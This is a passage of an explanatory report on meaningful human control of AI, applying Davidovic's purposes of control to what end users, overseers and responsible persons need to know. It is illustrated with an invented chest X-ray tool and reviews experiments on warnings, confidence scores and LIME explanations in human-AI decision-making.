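# What users, overseers and responsible persons each need to know about an AI system

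## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Armies, courts and hospitals use AI systems for decisions that can do serious harm, and policies on these systems commonly demand that a human stay in control. This demand is usually called *meaningful human control*. The term can be as narrow as someone pressing a button each time the system runs, or as broad as any supervision of how people build, buy and use the system. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argued in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023) that people must say what the control is for before they can choose between such arrangements. In her view, the purpose determines at what stage of the system's life the person should be involved and what kind of explanation that person needs.

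Her opening examples show how these needs differ. A classification algorithm marks a man as a combatant when he is carrying a carpet, not a rocket launcher. A tool for predicting reoffending has a known racial bias, and its designers deliberately set it to err toward false positives. Someone applies a climate model to a region that its training data did not cover. People want a human to step in each time, but that human would have to know what is in the image in the first case, what errors the tool tends to make in the second, and what data went into the model in the third.

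### Five purposes and three matches

Davidovic lists five purposes that human control can serve:

1. Safety and precision: a person is there to catch mistakes and prevent harm, and whichever arrangement measurably works best is the right one.
2. Responsibility and accountability: an institution wants to know whom to hold responsible for a failure, or why the decision was A and not B.
3. Morality and dignity: some hold that a machine lacks the moral reasoning needed to justify killing, or that death by machine violates human dignity.
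4. Democratic engagement and consent: the people to whom an algorithm applies should understand it well enough to accept it, refuse it or challenge its results.
5. Institutional stability: the mere appearance of control can sustain public trust, as with a backup driver who makes no statistical difference to an autonomous vehicle's safety.

Where the person should be placed depends on which of these purposes control serves. Control meant for safety belongs at deployment, and control meant to secure consent has to reach the people affected. On most accounts, dignity requires a human to be the last link in the chain leading to a death. Responsibility leaves more freedom. Davidovic allows that an institution might give control to whoever was previously responsible for such decisions, or even assign it arbitrarily, as long as the assignment is clear.

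That concession is doubtful. In the handbook chapter *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out that the law cannot declare someone to be in control just to have someone to hold accountable. The person must be in control by some independent test. Davidovic partly answers this objection, because she also asks that the responsible person know something.

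Near the end of her article, Davidovic takes three sentences to say what each person should know. Some end users care mainly about safety. They need to know only the common ways the system fails, and the only "explanation" they need is "to know when not to trust the system". People who need to control the algorithm might need explanations of its training data, so that they can anticipate when it will perform badly in a new environment. Where the aim is to assign responsibility, the responsible person should probably have enough of an explanation to form a *justified belief*, meaning a belief held on adequate grounds, whether or not it is true. Davidovic gives two reasons. Without such a belief, the person might never be justified in using the algorithm. Also, some accounts of responsibility include an epistemic condition, which requires that the person knew, or should have known, the relevant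 facts. On those accounts, ignorance might excuse the person from blame.

She only sketches these matches, hedging each one ("some end users", "might need", "probably") and citing no experiment for any of them. The claims also differ in kind. She says that one piece of knowledge is sufficient for end users, and that another may be necessary for the people exerting control. For responsible persons, she says what we would want, but doesn't specify whether the belief is that this output is correct, that the system is reliable, or that it is permissible to use it here. She offers no match for dignity or institutional stability, but suggests in passing that software that estimates why a decision came out as it did may sometimes be enough for accountability. She adds that responsibility needs a human being, because at present nobody can meaningfully hold a machine responsible.

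Davidovic also has no name for the people who need to exert control. This report uses *overseer* for the person who decides where and how a system may run and who must foresee or stop its failures. An *end user* acts on the system's outputs in daily work. A *responsible person* must answer, or take the blame, for decisions made with the system. Other frameworks start by sorting explanations by the recipient's role. Davidovic starts from purpose, although her matches also rely on roles.

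*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people's sense of responsibility for a drone crash, also ties what an overseer needs to the goal of oversight, but its details differ from Davidovic's. It advises interface designers to prioritize the overseer's knowledge and real causal influence on the outcome when the goal is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes. Both may matter less when the goal is better performance. Davidovic groups harm prevention and accuracy together under "safety and precision", and for some users with that purpose she asks for very little knowledge. Part of the difference is therefore terminology. The rest depends on whether a short list of known failures is enough to prevent harm, which needs to be tested by experiment.

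### The X-ray tool

An invented example will help to keep the three people apart. A hospital runs an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. On films taken with the patient standing, the tool is right 95% of the time. On films taken at the bedside it is right 65% of the time. At this hospital 80% of films are standing films and 20% are bedside films, so the tool's overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.76 + 0.13 = 0.89, or 89%.

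Doctors working alone are right on 80% of films of either kind.

The tool's overall accuracy of 89% is higher than the doctors', but it is badly misleading for the one film in five taken at the bedside. Out of 1,000 films, the tool misreads 40 of the 800 taken with the patient standing and 70 of the 200 taken at the bedside. Doctors alone would misread about 40 of those 200.

The end user is a ward doctor, who reads the tool's output and treats the patient. The overseer is a manager, who decides where the tool runs. The responsible person is the medical director, who authorises the tool and will answer for the harm it does. If Davidovic is right, the doctor needs to know that the tool does badly on bedside films, and the manager needs to know what films it was trained on, in case the next site differs from this one. The director needs grounds for a belief, but it is not obvious which belief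 a figure of 89% would justify.

### Opacity and the kinds of explanation

Many AI systems are hard to explain because they are opaque. People can see the inputs and outputs of an *opaque system* but cannot work out why it produced a given output. Abbink and colleagues attribute this opacity, especially in deep neural networks, to a design that even the designers find hard to understand fully. Such a network produces its output by arithmetic on a very large number of values set during training, and the individual values need not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise. *Explainable AI*, or XAI, refers to methods and documents intended to make a system's behaviour or outputs understandable to people.

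Some of these concern one output and some concern the system as a whole. An *output explanation* is an account of why the tool gave this finding for this film. *System-level information* consists of facts about the tool in general: its training data, its error rates, its known failures. The main kinds of explanation are these:

- Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output, for instance as a heat map laid over the film.
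- A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output.
- An example-based explanation presents similar past cases and their correct answers.
- A reason explanation states the considerations for and against the output in terms a person can weigh, as a colleague might.
- Documentation of data and errors records what the system learned from and how often it fails on which kinds of case.
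- Analysis of model internals examines the components inside the network that produce its behaviour.

Documentation is system-level information. Analysis of internals can yield either sort, and the other methods explain single outputs.

On this reading of Davidovic's proposal, neither the ward doctor nor the manager needs an explanation of particular outputs. Everything they need could be written down before the first patient arrives. Only the medical director's justified belief might depend on such explanations, and Davidovic does not say whether it does. She argues that full explainability is often unnecessary, in reply to writers on XAI, who often lament that it is impossible and conclude that we are stuck with the problems of opaque systems.

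The two kinds of information overlap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a well-known case of a classifier that learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It never failed, but it was responding to snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them. A feature attribution that highlights the snow in one picture is an output explanation. It also shows that the classifier will label any future picture of a husky in snow as a wolf.

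### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The British organisation Article 36 brought it to prominence in 2013. Abbink and colleagues recount the reasoning that some human control is necessary but not every form is sufficient, since a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Many states preferred this formula to a ban because it allowed some autonomous functions and avoided the old dispute over how to define autonomy. Writers on medicine, transport and decision support have since adopted the phrase.

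"Meaningful human control" still has no settled meaning. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* quotes several official wordings. The United States Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while the REAIM blueprint on responsible military AI asks for appropriate levels of human control. The United Nations' group of governmental experts acknowledges that the type and degree of human involvement need further clarification. The health literature is no more settled. In the review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, 59 passages endorsed the phrase as a guiding principle, six criticised it, and 103 took no position.

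Most writers agree that a human presence is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* gives the plainest reason, that the system may run at a pace and scale far beyond the person supervising it. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives a less obvious one. Developers test a weapon system together with its operators, and if the operators distrust correct outputs, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. She imagines testers who balk whenever a legitimate target stands next to something that only looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading information, and the testers then correctly rely on the algorithm. This change to what the operator sees improves safety, but it can undermine responsibility, because it is hard to say what the operator still contributes.

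Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a detailed philosophical definition. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They turn this into two necessary conditions on a system and the people around it.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts in its environment. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A system passes if it would have behaved differently to match different facts or reasons. The wolf classifier fails, however good its record, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Probabilistic systems can pass, but someone has to set a reliability threshold for each purpose. The X-ray tool might meet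 a reasonable threshold on standing films but not on bedside films.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. No one in this case both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its effects. The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one properly can be.

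This bears on Davidovic's division of labour. Suppose the manager knows all about the bedside films, while the medical director has heard only "89%". If the manager does not expect to answer for the harm, the tracing condition may fail, even though each of them has some of the right information. But the condition requires only being *in a position* to understand, so a director who could have asked the manager might satisfy it.

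Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found the tracking condition ambiguous between motivating reasons, roughly the considerations that move people, and normative reasons, those that count for or against an action. The difference matters when a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and so carries out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it tracks the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, and that a version based on the wrong kind of reason is morally problematic.

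Meaningful human control is human involvement sufficient for its purpose, such as safety or responsibility. This definition is loose because authors disagree too widely for a stricter one to fit most of their views. It fits Davidovic's view best, since she denies that one arrangement could serve every purpose.

### Purposes, types and targets

Davidovic (2025) returned to the subject, for weapons alone, in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Most policy proposals on AI weapons rely on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgment to reduce risk. She argues that humans can exert such control in various ways, and that policies will not be actionable until someone carefully classifies them. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2025), where she is a senior researcher, the classification has three dimensions. A policy should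 state the purpose of human engagement, its type, and its target, meaning what exactly the policy governs. The scheme should still guide design decisions about what information people need, where they fit in the process, and how oversight is structured.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), a preprint on military AI agents, gives examples of the types: control, judgment, deliberation, preserving intent and preserving values. Type and purpose can vary independently. Two people may both want somebody to be responsible for a weapon, but one may insist on human control while the other is satisfied if the weapon carries out the commander's intent. Similarly, a hospital's policy could govern the X-ray tool, the ward's routine for using it, or the decision to buy it, and each choice would bring different people into the question of who needs to know what.

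The 2026 list of purposes is shorter than the 2023 list. It omits democratic engagement, presumably because the targets of a weapon are not asked for consent. The preprint also introduces a minimum requirement for the kill chain, the series of steps that ends in a strike. Whatever type of involvement one favours, human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of the outcome. This requirement is in tension with the earlier article, which relied entirely on measurement to decide the human's role where safety was the aim. A weapon that proved safer with no human judgment behind its choice of target would have passed the earlier test but would not meet the new minimum.

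## What end users need: knowing when not to trust the system

An AI tool's advice can be right or wrong, and the person using the tool can follow the advice or not. That gives four outcomes:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The user does not follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. A user who rejects wrong advice may still make a bad decision, because their own answer may also be wrong. Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always match reliance. For example, a doctor may distrust a tool and still follow it because the ward is busy. Many experiments use "trust" to mean how often people follow a system, which measures reliance but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

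Davidovic claims that a user who cares mainly about safety needs to know the system's failure conditions, but not how it works internally. A *failure condition* is a recognisable kind of case in which the system errs more often than usual, such as the bedside films in the X-ray example.

### What one warning is worth

If the ward doctor follows the X-ray tool on every film, she is right 89% of the time. Suppose she learns that the tool does badly on bedside films. She now follows it on standing films and uses her own judgement on bedside films, where doctors are right 80% of the time:

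0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.76 + 0.16 = 0.92, or 92%.

Out of 1,000 films, the number misread falls from 110 to 80, and she still has no idea how the network works.

This result is also a counterexample to what *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes as the track-record argument. The argument is that if an authority reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdicts, because any half-measure risks making you less accurate. The tool is right 89% of the time and the doctor 80%, so by this argument she should always follow the tool. That would make her three percentage points less accurate than overriding it on the kind of film she reads better, which the averages don't show. Lange also rejects the argument, and proposes deferring by default, with exceptions.

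A single accuracy figure can't replace a warning about when not to trust the system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's, and could then revise their own. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others got no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. Workers who read the high figures followed the model more often. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports 81% agreement with the model when the stated accuracy was 95%, and 75% when it was 60%. Because each worker got at most one figure for all the predictions, it couldn't help them tell which ones were wrong.

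Halfway through, the workers learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained only about 1% of the variation in switching to the model's answer, down from about 6%. Two further experiments, with 757 and 1,042 people, varied the accuracy that workers observed, and this changed how often they followed the model, whatever figure they had read at the start. So experience partly corrects a misleading accuracy figure, at least for people who get their results back after twenty cases. A bonus of ten cents per correct answer made no detectable difference, but Yin and colleagues warn that life-or-death stakes might.

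The doctor's 92% depends on three conditions besides the warning. She has to recognise bedside films, she has to read them better than the tool does, and they have to be nearly the only cases on which she should overrule it.

### Recognising the failure condition

Suppose the doctor spots a share *r* of the bedside films, but also overrides the tool by mistake on a share *f* of the standing films. She is 15 points better than the tool on bedside films and 15 points worse on standing films, and there are four times as many standing films. If the films she confuses are no harder than the rest, her gain over always following the tool is

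0.2 × 0.15 × *r* − 0.8 × 0.15 × *f* = 0.03*r* − 0.12*f*.

Even if she spots every bedside film, the gain disappears once she overrides the tool on a quarter of the standing films. A vague warning, such as "be careful with poor images", could easily lead her to do that.

People often form vague rules about when to trust an AI. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) simulated an AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty online workers went through nine teaching examples with feedback and wrote down a rule after each. Only 25 got the rules right. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at musicians, and 11 wrote something irrelevant.

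On a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, workers with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the others 53.5. Some of that gap may come from differences in ability or attention, because nobody can randomly assign people to understand a lesson. As a group, the taught workers scored 58.2, about the same as an untaught group's 57.6. The comparison disadvantaged the taught workers, because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

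A later experiment came closer to giving people a written list of failures. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had people decide whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light, with help from a detection model. Everyone first read a card giving the model's accuracy overall and on several kinds of image, including 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. That is a real failure condition, but users can't apply it because they don't yet know whether the image contains a traffic light.

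People who had the card and the model's answers were right 77.2% of the time, no better than people alone (78.5%) or the model alone (79.0%). A separate group of 50 also took lessons on kinds of image where earlier participants had relied on the model too much or too little. Each lesson included a practice case, feedback and a description of the kind of image. This group reached 82.6%, a gain that was barely statistically significant. On this evidence, accuracy figures by subgroup may not help much until people have practised recognising the subgroups.

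End users also have to keep paying attention, even when the system is usually right. Buijsman recounts a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. A ward doctor who has got used to a good tool might similarly stop checking how the patient was positioned.

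Some failures leave no visible sign. Suppose a software update changes how one X-ray machine stores images, and the tool starts to misread them, although they look the same as before on the doctor's screen. Warning her about this problem won't help unless she is also told which machine took each image.

### Doing better than the tool

Suppose the doctor reads bedside films correctly only 60% of the time. Overriding the tool on those films gives her an overall accuracy of 0.76 + 0.12 = 88%, which is worse than always following it. The warning is true, but acting on it does harm unless she has another option, such as asking a radiologist.

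Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about an AI's failures on tasks that people found easy, moderate and hard. They recruited 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. A third worked alone, a third saw the answers of a simulated AI, and a third saw the same answers plus a short warning on 10 of the 30 cases. Each warning stated how often the AI failed on that kind of case. The AI was right on only 3 of those 10 cases and on 19 of the other 20.

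The bird task is the best evidence for Davidovic's view. When identifying two similar woodpeckers, people who saw the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the warnings removed that harm. These people could tell the woodpeckers apart once they stopped following the AI. With the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and the warnings made no significant difference.

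On the hotel reviews, people working alone were right only 56% of the time, and the warnings did not make people more accurate on the reviews that carried them. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate on this kind of review could have chosen the opposite answer and been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A usable warning may need to include advice on what to do.

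Across all 30 cases, people with warnings did better than people working alone on the review and bird tasks, but they did not do significantly better than people who had the AI without warnings on any of the three tasks. The two groups with the AI also did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted it, even on the bird task, where the warnings changed what people did.

The first result for language models showed no improvement from lessons. Mozannar and colleagues repeated their 2023 lessons using multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. People alone scored 52.8% and the model alone scored 72.9%. People working with the model scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement partly to the 20-point gap between the people's scores and the model's.

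Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) returned to this failure in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* and questioned the measure. A person may correctly judge that the model will get a question wrong and still not know the answer. In a user study, they instead measured how well people could predict whether the model would succeed, and teaching improved these predictions. This may be the better measure for safety, because outside a multiple-choice test, someone who knows an answer is doubtful can look it up, ask a colleague or leave the matter open.

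Most of these participants were online workers without special expertise. Cabrera and colleagues note that professionals may notice an AI's failures more often and so get less from the warnings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar caveat about people with enough prior knowledge to engage with a response. The ward doctor has that knowledge, so the experiments may understate how well she would do unaided and overstate how much a warning would help.

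### Failures that are not on the list

Stringham and colleagues also show how to measure how complete a list of failure conditions is. A condition's *coverage* is its share of all the system's errors. Its *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers within that condition. For the X-ray tool, bedside films account for 70 of 110 errors, so one short sentence about them gives a coverage of 64%. Their error ratio is 70/130, or 0.54.

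The errors of real systems can be much harder to anticipate. Stringham and colleagues took 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one required, and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer in three. They excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who knew to distrust GPT-4o on that skill would still have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors.

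Sorting the problems differently might catch more errors, and a lower cutoff certainly would, but it would also cause more false alarms. Both models are old. Still, the comparison suggests that as a model improves, its remaining errors may be too scattered to teach. A longer list would be harder for users to remember. Cabrera and colleagues recommend few and simple warnings because people start to ignore alerts that appear constantly.

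Someone also has to find the failure conditions. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four automatic methods could recover known failure patterns. One that simply prompted a language model came close, but the method behind the 2023 lessons did not. This may be another reason those lessons failed on exam questions. All four methods start from errors the model has already made, so none can reveal a kind of failure that has not yet occurred.

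An incomplete list can also do harm. Suppose that 50 of the 800 standing films show an implant, and that 30 of the tool's 40 errors on standing films fall among those 50. The doctor, who knows only about bedside films, follows the tool and misreads 30 of the implant films, when on her own she would have misread 10. She is still right 92% of the time overall, but she would have reached 94% if she had known about implants. Cabrera and colleagues believe that their warnings made people rely more on the AI wherever no warning appeared, although the difference from the group without warnings was not statistically clear. The extra reliance did no damage in their experiment because the AI was 95% accurate on those cases, but it would do damage on the implant films, where the tool makes more errors than the doctor.

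A list of a tool's common failures cannot cover every reason to overrule it. One of Lange's grounds for withholding deference is that the user has evidence the system plausibly did not consider. The ward doctor may know that her patient had part of a lung removed years ago. To judge whether the tool took this into account, she needs to know whether it receives only the film or the patient's records too. That is more than a list of common failures would tell her, but much less than an account of the tool's internal workings.

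### Putting the warning on the case

Designers can have the system show how uncertain each output is, rather than expecting users to remember when it fails. Systems usually do this with a *confidence score*, an estimate of how likely the output is to be correct. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the outputs are actually correct, so that 70% of outputs with a score of 70% are correct.

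Calibration alone isn't enough. If the X-ray tool displayed 89% on every film, its scores would be perfectly calibrated for this hospital but of no use to the doctor. She also needs the scores to be higher on films the tool reads more accurately, such as 95% on standing films and 65% on bedside films. She could then compare each score with her own 80% accuracy without having to recognise the type of film.

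With *abstention*, the system gives no answer when its score is below a chosen threshold. With those scores and a threshold of 80%, the tool would answer on the 800 standing films and leave the 200 bedside films to the doctor, and the result would be the same 92%. Abstention doesn't help if the doctor reads the remaining films less accurately than the tool would have. It also doesn't catch errors that come with high scores, so if the tool displays 95% on the implant films, neither the score nor the threshold will prevent the 30 errors.

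The evidence that people use such signals well is mixed. In the traffic-light experiment, participants saw a confidence score with every prediction, but those who had not been given the lessons did no better than people working alone. Mozannar and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which people predicting incomes did better when they saw estimates of both their own reliability and the AI's. That display gives users the comparison the doctor needs. It also fits an exploratory finding by Yin and colleagues that people adjust their reliance by comparing their own score with the model's.

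Direct advice to use or ignore the AI on a particular case worked less well. People who got this advice along with the traffic-light lessons scored 79.9%, against 82.6% for those who got the lessons alone, and they took longer over each image. On the exam questions, people who got the advice without the lessons scored 69.8%, about five points below those who got neither, though that difference could be due to chance.

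Language models can also express doubt in words. Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs that help people detect an unreliable expert, such as hesitation and self-doubt. But GPT-3.5 did produce hesitant text in the exam experiment, sometimes stating that the question did not contain enough information. Mozannar and colleagues think this already helped people see when not to trust it. Like a numerical score, hesitant wording is a useful warning only if the hesitant answers are wrong more often than the confident ones.

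Designers can also train a separate model to decide whether the AI or the person should handle each case. Mozannar and colleagues (2021) give reasons for leaving that choice to the person: law or accountability may forbid a machine to make the final decision, conditions in use may differ from those in training, and the person may have information that the AI lacks. If a hospital relies on the tool to abstain, doctors don't have to learn when it fails, but the manager who sets the threshold for abstaining has to know how accurate both the tool and the doctors are on each kind of film.

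## Whether explaining individual outputs improves users' reliance

If Davidovic is right that safety-minded users need only a system's failure conditions, explaining its individual outputs should add little. People who develop such explanations hope they will expose errors that nobody has listed, since no list of failures is complete. The ward doctor may not know that the X-ray tool misreads films with implants, but she could still overrule the tool if a heat map highlighted the implant instead of the lung. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help users in this way, and several used a method called LIME to generate the explanations.

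### How LIME explains an output

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") in 2016. It is a feature-attribution method that needs no access to the inside of a system, only the ability to run it on new inputs. To explain why a classifier called a review positive, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random.
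2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of "positive".
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a simple model to these results, usually a sum with one score per word.

The fitted scores minimize Σ *w*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the simple model's estimate of that probability, and *w*(*z*) is the copy's weight. The display then highlights the words with the largest scores.

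The result can misdescribe the classifier. Take an invented review that consists of the words "not bad":

| Words kept | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 1 |
| not | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| (none) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

On its own, "not" makes no difference to the classifier, while "bad" counts heavily against a positive review. The classifier responds to the combination of the two words, which a sum of separate scores can't represent. The best-fitting sum gives "not" a score of +0.53 and "bad" a score of +0.13, so a user would wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "not" as a strong sign of a positive review and "bad" as a weak one.

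LIME has other weaknesses. The classifier may treat reviews with missing words differently from ordinary reviews. Because LIME deletes words at random, a second run can produce different scores. Even a perfect attribution shows only which words affected the output, not whether the output is correct.

### Explanations that win agreement

Earlier studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in those studies the AI alone was still more accurate than the people it was helping. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

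This effect can be large. Suppose a doctor uses a tool that gives the correct yes-or-no answer for 89 of every 100 X-ray films, and a heat map makes her accept an extra tenth of its right answers and an extra tenth of its wrong ones. In every 100 films, she gains 8.9 correct readings and loses 1.1. Her accuracy rises by 7.8 percentage points, although she is no better at telling the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

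Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation was either LIME highlights or phrases a researcher had picked. For the LSAT, it was a short written argument.

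On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights for that answer reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations had no significant benefit on the book reviews or the LSAT questions either. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, people did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes when they saw highlights. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less because most of those mistakes were easy to spot.

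They also tried showing people arguments for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one, which was also the problem with warnings on hard tasks.

This experiment comes close to a direct test of Davidovic's claim. The comparison group already had the AI's confidence score as a signal of when not to trust it, and explanations added no measurable benefit. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews and also found support for giving people information about errors. Information about the AI's accuracy helped people more than heat maps did to tell when the AI was the better judge of a review and when they were. This is probably because a heat map doesn't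 show how often the AI's answers are true.

To measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to know what they thought before they saw it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two such measures in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023):

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
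- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The size of the drop in relative self-reliance is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.0% to 24.6%.

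In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, see an AI's advice and then revise their answers. About half also saw LIME highlights. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them. Buijsman reports that people in the group without highlights were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it. People kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. He concludes that an AI with 86% accuracy made no difference because people didn't follow it. But anyone who always followed it on these reviews would have scored 50%, less than people scored before seeing the advice. Both scores also come from the group without highlights, so we can't use them to tell whether highlights help.

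### Clinicians shown biased models

Most of these participants were online workers judging reviews. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used.

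The researchers deliberately trained some of the AI models to be biased. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

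Some of these heat maps did point to the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model might be using bone density as a sign of age, and infer that it was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. The warning "this model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" would have given them the conclusion directly. The trial didn't test such a warning, but it does show that an accurate clue about a model's faulty reasoning may not be enough, even for professionals.

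A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the medical literature, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with both the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

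*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explaining the AI's outputs made no significant difference. A few kinds of explanation could still help, since this result averages over many kinds.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

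Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that some explanations reduce overreliance. They hypothesize that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as working out the answer, many people will accept what the AI tells them. In their example, an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking that list is about as hard as estimating the meal's calories yourself.

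In one experiment, people had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

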